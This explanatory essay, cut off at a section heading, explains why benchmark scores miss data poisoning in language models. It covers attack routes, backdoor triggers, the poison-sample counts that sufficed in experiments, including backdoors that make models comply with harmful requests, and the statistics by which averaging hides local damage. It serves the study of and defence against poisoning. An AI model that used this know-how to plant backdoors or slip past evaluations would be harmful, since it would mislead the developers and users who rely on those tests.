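# Why standard benchmarks miss data-poisoning damage in deployed models

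## What data poisoning is and what a benchmark score measures

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples has some influence over the result. People who buy, release or oversee these models judge them largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A poisoned model can match a clean one on the benchmarks its buyer runs and still give corrupted answers about one company, on one kind of task, or whenever a certain phrase appears.

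### Where the training examples come from

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and automatic summarisers, learns in several stages, and different people have access to each one.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and trains the model to predict how each passage continues. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get text into that collection. Attacks on later stages need access to some part of the training pipeline that ordinary web users don't have, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion pages as a possible route for outsiders, who can post there without having a website of their own. Posted text may still not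 reach a model, because developers filter what their crawlers collect. Graf and colleagues therefore built an analysis, HALFLIFE, to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering.

The developer next fine-tunes the model, training it further on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Organisations often get these pairs from crowdsourcing or open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting them. Outside contractors also supply some of the data, and an attacker might infiltrate one, though according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers have done less work on whether this is feasible in practice.

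In preference training, annotators compare candidate answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer then trains the model to give answers like the preferred ones, often with the help of a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the annotators' choices. The obvious way to tamper with this process is to flip some of the labels, an attack that *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses. It is unclear how easily an attacker could join the annotators. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, documents crowdsourcing of preference data at scale but treats the attacker's access to that workforce as an assumption that nobody can verify. When training uses rule-based rewards instead, a program checks each answer, so no outside preference labels are involved, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*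 (2026) explains. This protects training only if one trusted party runs the whole process. Other researchers have poisoned this kind of training where untrusted machines generate the answers.

Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning examples that another model wrote. A developer who vets every human contributor can still miss tampering with that model. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which biases planted during fine-tuning passed from a teacher model to its student and grew stronger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) measured a milder case in *Spinning Language Models*. They had a corrupted summariser write positive summaries of articles containing a chosen word, then added those summaries to a second model's training data. The second model wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of articles containing the word, compared with 41.2% for an uncorrupted model.

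### General damage and narrow damage

Some poisoning makes a model worse overall. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies this as availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because the aim is to make the system unusable. For example, early spam filters started blocking legitimate mail after training on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. Such faults affect nearly all inputs, and NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal them, so an ordinary benchmark detects this kind of damage reasonably well.

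Narrow poisoning is meant to change a model's behaviour on a small set of inputs and leave the rest alone. The attacker can mark out those inputs with a trigger, a cue such as a phrase or a date that switches the corrupted behaviour on. A backdoor is corrupted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The attacker can also use task-level poisoning, in which the corrupted behaviour belongs to an ordinary task and needs no special trigger. For instance, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models that insert a chosen year, animal, place or name into the poems and stories they write, but behave normally on other tasks. A user sets off the behaviour by asking for a poem or story.

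The distinction between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest. An attacker can choose an everyday word as the trigger, and ordinary users will then set off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. Its makers draw items, such as questions or news articles to summarise, from a larger pool. The model answers every item, and a scoring rule turns each answer into a number, which is 1 or 0 for a multiple-choice question. For a summary it may be a ROUGE score, which measures how many words and word sequences the model's summary shares with one that a person wrote. The aggregate score is the average of the item scores, so a fault that affects few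 items changes it very little. An evaluator can also separately score a slice, a subset of the items with the same topic, task, entity or format.

A score describes how one model answered a benchmark's items under its scoring rule, but buyers and developers want to know how the model will perform on their own future inputs. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in research, policy and industry about how they deal with this gap. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to rank models, and a low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. People in product and policy work often built their own tests because the public ones did not resemble their use. The sample was small and entirely US-based.

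Even cautious readers tend to draw two inferences from benchmark scores that are reasonable for accidental faults but unreliable for poisoning. They expect a model to do about as well on similar inputs as on the test items, and they assume that a new version with the same score as the old one has probably not got worse. If the test items resemble the inputs that users will send, an accidental fault should appear about as often in the test as in use. With poisoning, the attacker chooses which inputs the fault affects, and has every reason to choose ones that nobody is testing.

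### Three numbers for one poisoned model

Suppose a newspaper buys a summarising model that someone has poisoned. Whenever an article names Aldermoor Foods, an invented company, the model's summary makes the company look better than the article does. The company's name is the trigger, so this is a backdoor. If the attacker had made the model flatter any company that appears in an earnings report, it would be task-level poisoning. An evaluator who knows the trigger and its effect collects 1,000 business articles about other companies and 200 about Aldermoor, then calculates three figures.

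Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that the attack does not target. If 900 of the 1,000 summaries about other companies get the main facts right, clean accuracy is 90%. The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. If 160 of the 200 summaries of Aldermoor articles are flattering, the attack success rate is 80%. Spillover is the share of untargeted inputs on which the model shows that behaviour. If 5 of the 1,000 summaries about other companies are flattering, spillover is 0.5%.

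None of these figures can be calculated from the other two. Each lower row of the table differs from the top row in one number.

| Version of the summariser | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | 90% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Poison that barely took hold | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Flattery for most companies | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Flattery for Aldermoor, worse summaries overall | 70% | 80% | 0.5% |

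A benchmark that contains no Aldermoor articles and checks only the facts gives the first three versions the same score. But if the scoring rule marks a flattering summary as wrong, spillover limits clean accuracy, and the third version could not score above 40%. Neither spillover nor clean accuracy limits the attack success rate, because it is measured on different inputs.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built something very close to this example. Their summariser, trained on BBC articles, wrote more positive summaries when a text contained the word "Mercedes". On articles without the word, its ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared single words, was 41.7, the same as the original model's. It wrote positive summaries for 41.3% of those articles and for 70.1% of articles with the word. The original model already wrote positive summaries for 41.2% of the articles with the word, so the attack added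 28.9 percentage points. The original model serves here as a reference model, a comparable model that the evaluator believes to be unpoisoned.

The same experiments show that ROUGE-1 and the share of positive summaries can change independently. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov repeated the attack on a large collection of newspaper articles, ROUGE-1 without the trigger again held steady at 38.6, but the share of positive summaries with the trigger rose by only 2.5 points, so the attack largely failed. On a set of patents, the share of positive summaries for trigger-free texts, which the attack did not target, fell from 83.6% to 44.3%. This change was in the opposite direction from spillover, and ROUGE-1 on the same texts fell by only 0.7 points.

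*PoisonForge*, by Sun and colleagues, describes a similar pair of models, poisoned versions of the freely downloadable Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. Each differed from its original by an average of 0.8 percentage points across three standard benchmarks. Their mean attack success rates were also close, at 43.8% and 46.5%, but mean spillover was 1.38% for the Llama model and 0.16% for the Qwen model.

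Researchers can fill in every column because they work with planted poison, a known fault they deliberately put into the model. The newspaper in the example can measure only clean accuracy unless it already suspects Aldermoor. Researchers can also use planted poison to grade tests for poisoning, in which case they count models instead of inputs. The detection rate is the share of poisoned models that a test flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

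### BadNets, and how studies report poisoning now

The practice of reporting clean accuracy beside attack success goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack. *BadNets* examines the risk of outsourcing the training of a neural network, which a user might do because training was expensive. The user checks the finished network on a private validation set, a collection of test examples that the trainer never sees, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some target. A malicious trainer therefore has two goals, to meet the user's target and to make the network fail on inputs with the trigger, and the paper measures each separately.

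Gu and colleagues' first experiment used handwritten digits. The trigger was a small bright mark in the corner of the image, and the poisoned training images carried wrong labels so that the network would read each marked digit as the next one up. On unmarked digits, the poisoned network's error rate was 0.48%, slightly lower than a clean network's 0.50%. It misread more than 99% of the marked digits in the way the attacker intended. Gu and colleagues concluded that a validation set containing only clean images is not enough to detect the attack.

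The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. A clean network averaged 90.0% accuracy on signs without the sticker. Three poisoned networks, one for each sticker design, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and they classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The paper's introduction puts the loss of clean accuracy at under 1%, which is true for two of the designs but not for the one at 87.1%. That network's accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each kind of sign separately would have had reason to investigate. Gu and colleagues also checked that the sticker alone did not cause the errors. In a variant where the attacker's goal was any wrong answer, the clean network still classified 82.0% of stickered signs correctly, compared with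 1.3% for the poisoned one.

By 2025, the two measurements had become routine. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers and formally defined the attack success rate as the average, over the targeted test inputs, of a success function that the attacker supplies. The function returns 1 or 0 for a classifier, but for generated text it can return anything in between, such as a degree of toxicity. They also broaden clean accuracy to "clean performance", because accuracy in the strict sense only suits classifiers; a study of summarisers reports ROUGE instead. They distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training procedure. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's "Mercedes" model is an example of model poisoning, though an evaluator who has only the finished model faces the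 same problem either way.

According to the review, papers commonly count an attack as successful when its success rate passes 90%, and clean accuracy usually falls by about 1 to 2% as attackers add more poison. Both figures are weak evidence of how poisoned models behave in deployment. Researchers designed these attacks to keep clean accuracy high, and an attack that sharply reduced it would have been harder to publish. An attack can also do harm at success rates well below 90%. For example, a summariser that flattered Aldermoor in four articles out of ten would be a serious problem for the newspaper.

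Fendley and colleagues do not list spillover separately among the review's six measures, but they allow clean performance to consist of several metrics, so a careful study could include it there. Sun and colleagues measure it separately because, they argue, earlier security benchmarks did not test whether poisoned behaviour stayed within its target task.

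## How averaging hides a local failure

A benchmark's aggregate score is an average over all its items, so a change in one slice affects the score only in proportion to the slice's size. Suppose an evaluator divides a benchmark into k slices that do not overlap. The first slice holds a share w₁ of the items and its accuracy changes by d₁, the second holds a share w₂ and its accuracy changes by d₂, and so on. The change in the aggregate score, D, is then

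D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

If poison harms only one slice of a benchmark, the overall score falls by the drop in accuracy on that slice multiplied by the slice's share of the items. A slice with 1% of the items can therefore lower the score by at most one percentage point, even if the model goes from answering all of them correctly to answering none correctly.

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, covers 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the exam, gives the number of test questions as 14,079, but *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 14,042. If poisoning changes a model's answers to ten of the 14,042 questions from right to wrong, its score falls by 0.07 percentage points.

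A large drop in accuracy on a few subjects can barely change a benchmark's overall score. MMLU's clinical knowledge and professional medicine subjects have 537 questions between them, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. That is 3.8% of MMLU. If accuracy on both subjects fell by 10 points, the MMLU score would fall by 0.38 points. Developers often average several benchmarks, and in an equally weighted average of three, the same loss would shrink to 0.13 points.

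### How much a score varies by chance

Before reading anything into a small fall, an evaluator needs to know how much the score could have varied anyway. The benchmark's makers could have picked other questions that were just as suitable, and the model would have scored slightly differently on them. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. When each item scores 1 or 0, a model with accuracy a on n independent items has a standard error of

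√(a(1 − a)/n)

In about 95% of such draws, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

For a model with 70% accuracy on MMLU, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/14,042), or about 0.39 points. Getting ten more questions wrong lowers the score by less than a fifth of that. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a benchmark compiled from medical licensing exams, with 1,273 English test questions. At 50% accuracy, its standard error is about 1.4 points. Even on this shorter test, ten more wrong answers lower the score by 0.79 points, only a little over half a standard error.

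Scoring a slice separately makes a local loss easier to see, although the slice's score is noisier. For the 537 medical questions in MMLU, the standard error at 70% accuracy is 2.0 points, so a 10-point fall is about five standard errors in the slice's score but only one in the MMLU score. In general, averaging a slice with the rest of the test multiplies its loss by w, its share of the items, but multiplies the standard error by √w if accuracy is similar throughout. Measured in standard errors, the loss in the aggregate score is therefore √w times the loss in the slice's score.

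The simple formula often understates the uncertainty. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for such clusters in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP, a reading test, rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Evaluators' choices add more variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that when a second model grades the answers, the usual error estimates ignore the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting the final number from one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

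NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance on the wider population of similar questions. The ten lost MMLU questions are a real fall in benchmark accuracy, which has no uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. Buyers usually care about generalized accuracy, which needs wider error bars. But generalized accuracy is also an average, so even a perfect measurement of it would show a change of only 0.07 points if the poison affected the same share of the wider population.

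### Comparing two models on the same questions

An evaluator who has a reference model can compare the two models question by question. If they had answered separate sets of MMLU questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 × 0.39, or 0.55 points. When both answer the same set, an unusually easy or hard selection of questions raises or lowers both scores together, and much of that luck drops out of the difference. Miller gives the paired standard error as

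√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' item scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the 0.55 points become 0.39. This is close to what Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across more than 100,000 pairs of models: on many benchmarks, the paired error of a difference is about the same as the error of a single score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to many models at once.

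A poisoned model and its own earlier checkpoint may agree on far more items than a typical pair of models. When every item is scored right or wrong, the items on which both models agree add almost nothing to the noise in the comparison. If the models disagree on m items, chance typically produces a net difference of about √m items. Suppose the only change on MMLU is that the poisoned model misses ten questions the checkpoint answered correctly. Chance would typically produce a net difference of about three, so a loss of ten stands out. If gains and losses were equally likely, all ten changes would be losses only about once in 1,000 times.

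Near-copies of a model can differ on many questions. Singh collected published item-by-item results for compressed models, which developers shrink so that they cost less to run, and compared each with its original. On MMLU, one model was right and the other wrong on a median of 14% of questions. Compression differs from poisoning, but this figure gives some idea of how many answers can change when a developer alters a model. On the full test, 14% is about 1,970 questions. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, chance alone would typically shift the net score by about 44 questions, the square root of 1,970. A net loss of ten would therefore be too small to detect, since it would take a loss of about 87 questions, or 0.6 points, to pass the usual 95% threshold.

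Singh objects that evaluators often treat finding no significant difference between models as proof that they are equivalent, when a small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two models. To support a claim of equivalence, the evaluator has to declare a margin in advance and then show that the difference lies within it. Singh calculates that, with the typical disagreement on MMLU, a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 items for an 80% chance of passing if the models' true accuracies are equal. The requirement rises with the inverse square of the margin, so ruling out a difference of 0.07 points would take about 1.7 million items. Testing for a 2-point margin is feasible, but a model that answered 280 fewer MMLU questions correctly would still fall within it.

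Some of the remaining noise arises because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of test questions and finds that it is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Evaluators can reduce it by averaging the scores of several answers to each question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance for a model near 50% accuracy. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4, or roughly three to seven problems. Averaging makes the result on those 164 problems more precise but provides no information about performance on any other problem.

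### Gains elsewhere can cancel a local loss

The slice formula adds gains and losses together, so a model can get much worse on one slice without its aggregate score falling. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on new data, most of it good and some of it poisoned. Accuracy on MMLU's 537 medical questions falls by 20 points, a loss of about 107 questions. Accuracy on the other 13,505 rises by 0.8 points, a gain of about 108. The MMLU score stays the same, and if accuracy on the other questions had risen by a full point, the developer would have reported a higher score.

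Ordinary changes to a model, such as compression, often change which questions it gets right while barely changing its average score. Dutta and colleagues found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less, while 5% or more of the answers could flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Singh's larger collection covers 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median share of items that changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models still differed in which items they got right.

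Updates that improve a model also break some of its answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study negative flips, which are answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of formerly right answers that become wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used successive versions of several models to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the reference judgments more often overall than version 3.1 did, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right.

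Reporting negative flips beside the score reveals losses that a net change hides, and it would help in the medical example. As a test for poisoning, it has two limits. First, the negative flip rate is itself an average. If the fine-tuned model had started at 70% accuracy in every subject and lost no questions outside medicine, its negative flip rate would be 29% in the medical slice but only 1.1% across MMLU. Second, a flip does not reveal its cause. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, an update to Alibaba's Qwen models changed the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth from "blue whale" to "howler monkey". An attacker could have planted an error like that, but ordinary updates produce many like it.

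### What another training run would have scored

The error bars above apply to two models that have already been trained. An evaluator who suspects the training data also needs to estimate how much the score would have changed if the developer had retrained the model without the suspect examples. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of its examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

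Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. The standard deviation of their MMLU scores was 0.57 points. The models averaged 25.9% on this four-option test, barely better than guessing, so the figure may not carry over to stronger models. When they chose between the full texts of the answers instead of the letters A to D, they averaged 37.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.22 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of a training run, on three separate sets of data. The three models scored 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3% on MMLU but varied more on a test of common sense, from 63.1% to 64.8%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) fully reran the training of a 3-billion-parameter model and reported averages between 54.0% and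 54.5% over a group of benchmarks.

Other results are less stable. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored the last 30 saved checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters and found a range of 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a science exam. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reported that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds even when the order of the data stayed the same. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a company study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, blamed its disappointing scores on the training data, and built five more datasets to fix the problem. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect they had spent several weeks attributing to the data was smaller than that spread. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a collapse happens.

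A fall of 0.07 points is smaller than the variation in any of these experiments. Most of the models are small by current standards, and full training runs are expensive to repeat, so there is much less evidence about the largest deployed models. Seeds may not always add to the noise. Wang compared pairs of seeds and found more significant differences than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark, but fewer on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Seeds can also change individual answers without changing the total score. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) describes two fine-tuned models that both score 60% but share only 20% of their predictions. An evaluator comparing them question by question would find hundreds of changes per thousand items, even though neither model was poisoned.

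### The chance of testing no affected item

All of this assumes that the test contains some items the poison affects. It may contain none. Let p be the affected share of the pool from which the test items come. A randomly drawn item is unaffected with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, two items are both unaffected with probability (1 − p)², and a test of n items contains no affected item with probability

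(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.01%, or one item in 10,000. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected item, the evaluator needs (0.9999)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05/ln 0.9999, which is about 30,000. For small p, n is approximately 3/p. The table applies the formula to random tests of the same sizes as MedQA and MMLU.

| Affected share of the pool | Chance that 1,273 items include none | Chance that 14,042 items include none | Items needed for a 95% chance of including one |
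|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | Under 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 88% | 25% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 87% | About 300,000 |

These figures are optimistic for the evaluator, because the model may not fail on every affected item in the test. If the attack success rate is 80%, the chance of seeing a failure on any one item is 0.8p, and the 30,000 items become about 37,500. The scoring rule must also count the failure as wrong, and someone must notice it among thousands of ordinary mistakes. The formula also assumes independent draws. If affected questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, a test of a given size is more likely to miss all of them.

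With a backdoor, p can be exactly zero, because the pool may contain no items with the trigger. The chance of missing the backdoor is then (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, no matter how many items the evaluator draws from that pool. To have any chance of finding it, the evaluator would need items from a different source.

### Four quantities that people confuse

People often say that poisoning affects a small percentage without saying of what. It could be a percentage of the training examples, the test cases or the inputs the model handles after deployment. Suppose the newspaper's summariser that flatters Aldermoor Foods had 50,000 training examples, 100 of them planted by the attacker. Suppose also that the newspaper tested it on 1,000 articles before using it to summarise 5,000 a month.

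| Quantity | In the Aldermoor example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Poison's share of the training data | 100 of 50,000 examples, or 0.2% | Whether the model learns the behaviour |
| Affected share of test items | None of 1,000 articles, or 0% | Whether the test can reveal it |
| Affected share of real queries | 50 of 5,000 articles a month, or 1% | How often users encounter it |
| Harm per failure | Readers think a company is healthier than it is | How much each failure matters |

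With an attack success rate of 80%, the newspaper produces about 40 flattering summaries a month, so the expected harm is about 40 times the harm of one. This calculation doesn't use the 0.2% or the 0%, the two figures that a developer and an evaluator are most likely to have.

The share of training data that is poisoned does not by itself predict the error rate. The medical poisoning study replaced 0.5% or 1.0% of its models' training tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, but this did not mean that the same percentage of answers would be wrong. If the poisoned text all concerns one drug, the damage may fall mostly on questions about that drug, and the error rate then depends on how often people ask about it.

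The affected share of real queries depends on who uses the model. A financial newspaper might send the summariser an Aldermoor article every day, while a sports site might never send one. Both could buy the same model and see the same benchmark score but face very different risks. The attacker may also be able to raise the share after the test, for example by issuing press releases that name the company.

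Some errors do more harm than others, but an ordinary accuracy score counts them all equally. On MMLU, a wrong answer about a patient's treatment lowers the score as much as a wrong answer about the date of a battle. An evaluator could weight the items by the harm an error would do, but would first have to decide which errors matter most to the people using the model.

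## How training keeps the damage local, and when it spreads

A benchmark average hides a local failure only if the model keeps working everywhere else. Training often keeps the damage local, because a model that fits both the clean and the poisoned examples has a lower training error than one that fits only one kind. But the damage can spread, and in some experiments a narrow set of bad examples changed a model's behaviour on subjects the examples didn't cover.

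### How one model can fit clean and poisoned examples

During training, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the output that each example calls for. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average loss. If a share ε of the examples is poison and θ stands for the parameters, the average loss is

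L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

where L_clean is the average loss on the clean examples and L_poison is the average loss on the poisoned ones. For the summariser that flatters Aldermoor Foods, 100 of the 50,000 training examples were planted, so ε is 0.002.

A model that flatters Aldermoor and summarises every other company honestly has a low clean loss and a low poison loss, so their weighted sum is also low. If it summarised Aldermoor honestly too, the clean loss would stay low but the poison loss would be high. If it flattered every company, it would fit the poison but have a high clean loss.

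This solution exists only if the poisoned inputs are separable from the clean ones, meaning that the model can tell them apart. Suppose the clean data also contain 300 honest summaries of Aldermoor articles, and nothing distinguishes those articles from the 100 planted ones. Language models usually train with a loss that is lowest when the model predicts each kind of output as often as it occurs. The model with the lowest loss would then flatter Aldermoor in about a quarter of its summaries of such articles, so the honest examples would weaken the attack.

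The model also needs enough spare capacity to represent the exception along with the ordinary rule. For example, a simple spam filter might give each word a weight and block a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. If a word never appears in ordinary mail, training can set its weight to fit the poisoned examples without changing the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail. If the filter had no separate weight for that word, it could fit those examples only by changing weights that ordinary mail depends on.

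A model can learn the poison even when only 0.2% of the training examples are poisoned. Each training step moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss, and this direction is a weighted sum of a part from the clean examples and a part from the poisoned ones. The clean part dominates at first but shrinks as the model learns the clean examples. The poisoned part persists until the model has learned the poison too, and clean examples without the trigger do little to oppose it. Adding clean data lowers the poisoned fraction ε but also lengthens training. Over one pass through the data, the model still sees the same number of poisoned examples, so their combined effect may change little.

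But the loss depends only on the training examples. If these include no clean examples of some kind of input, a model that behaves badly on such inputs can have the same loss as one that behaves well. So although a contained solution can exist, training may not find it.

### How much spare capacity a backdoor needs

Manoj and Blum (2021) define spare capacity precisely in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They call inputs irrelevant if they have zero probability of appearing in ordinary data. The memorization capacity of a learning problem is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a model could label in any way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly.

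For an attacker, the relevant sets are those that an allowed trigger can produce. Manoj and Blum prove that if the memorization capacity for these sets is at least one, a successful backdoor attack exists, and if it is zero, no such attack is possible. A capacity of k is enough for k backdoors at once. In their proof, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is proportional to

(V + log(1/δ))/f

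f is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The formula does not depend on the amount of clean data, so poison can succeed even when it is a vanishingly small fraction of the training set.

Linear classifiers, such as the spam filter, show both possibilities. If the model has d input dimensions and ordinary data vary in only s of them, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. But if ordinary inputs fill a region with no gaps, the capacity can be zero. Any shift in the boundary between the two labels then changes some ordinary answers, so the model cannot learn the poison without losing accuracy on clean data.

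The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It covers classifiers with two labels, neither very rare, and assumes that some available model labels every ordinary input correctly. It assumes that training finds a model with the lowest possible error on the training set, and that adding the trigger does not change the right answer. Language models write open-ended text, for which no perfect model is available, and their training only approximates the lowest loss. An everyday trigger such as a company's name also falls outside the theorem, because ordinary articles contain it. The theorem therefore explains how a backdoor can leave clean accuracy unchanged, but it cannot give the probability that a particular language model will learn one.

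Manoj and Blum also found that adversarial training, in which the model is trained on the worst allowed alteration of each example, can expose poison that doesn't show up in clean accuracy. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. However, the developer has to know what sorts of trigger an attacker might use, and the calculation may be impractical for large models.

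### About 250 documents across four model sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a larger training set dilutes poison. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also tried half and double the clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran every setting with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

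The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it is very high for gibberish. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

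Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, with an attack success rate above 80%, once its data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Manoj and Blum's formula does not predict that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant across model sizes, because V usually grows with the model. Experiments found a constant number for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but this may not hold for larger models or more complicated behaviours.

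On clean inputs, the main experiment checked only whether the models' text remained coherent, again using perplexity. A model could lose some of its knowledge and still pass this check. The benchmark comparisons come from two other experiments.

In one experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, and taught it to switch to German after a trigger. They then compared it with the original on eight benchmarks. The largest change was a fall of one percentage point on LogiQA, a reasoning test, from 23.0% to 22.0%. When they reran LogiQA on the original model, it scored 1.5 points above its published result, so a one-point fall is unremarkable. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, but this mostly stopped after further training on clean text.

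The other comparison shows how a badly chosen reference model can mislead an evaluator. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned to make the model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Its score on ARC-Easy, a school science test, fell from 95% to 75%. But a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell even further, to 50%, and the three models ranked in the same order on two other benchmarks. Part of the loss arose because the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers, so the models then had trouble answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. The poisoned model therefore looks damaged or better than normal depending on whether an evaluator compares it with the original or with the clean fine-tuned model. The researchers tested only one poisoned model and used 100 questions per benchmark, so each score has a standard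 error of about four or five points.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tested poison as a way for a dataset's owner to find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The poisoned text leads the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the paper found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on seven common benchmarks.

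The models had only 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and Bouaziz and colleagues deliberately undertrained them, on 5 to 10 billion tokens, to save computing time. Both clean and poisoned models scored between 23.9% and 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Poison could hardly have lowered those scores, so their stability doesn't show that the models kept their knowledge. ARC-Easy and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, are more informative because the models scored well above chance on them. No poisoned model differed from its clean counterpart by more than 1.6 points on either test.

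### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

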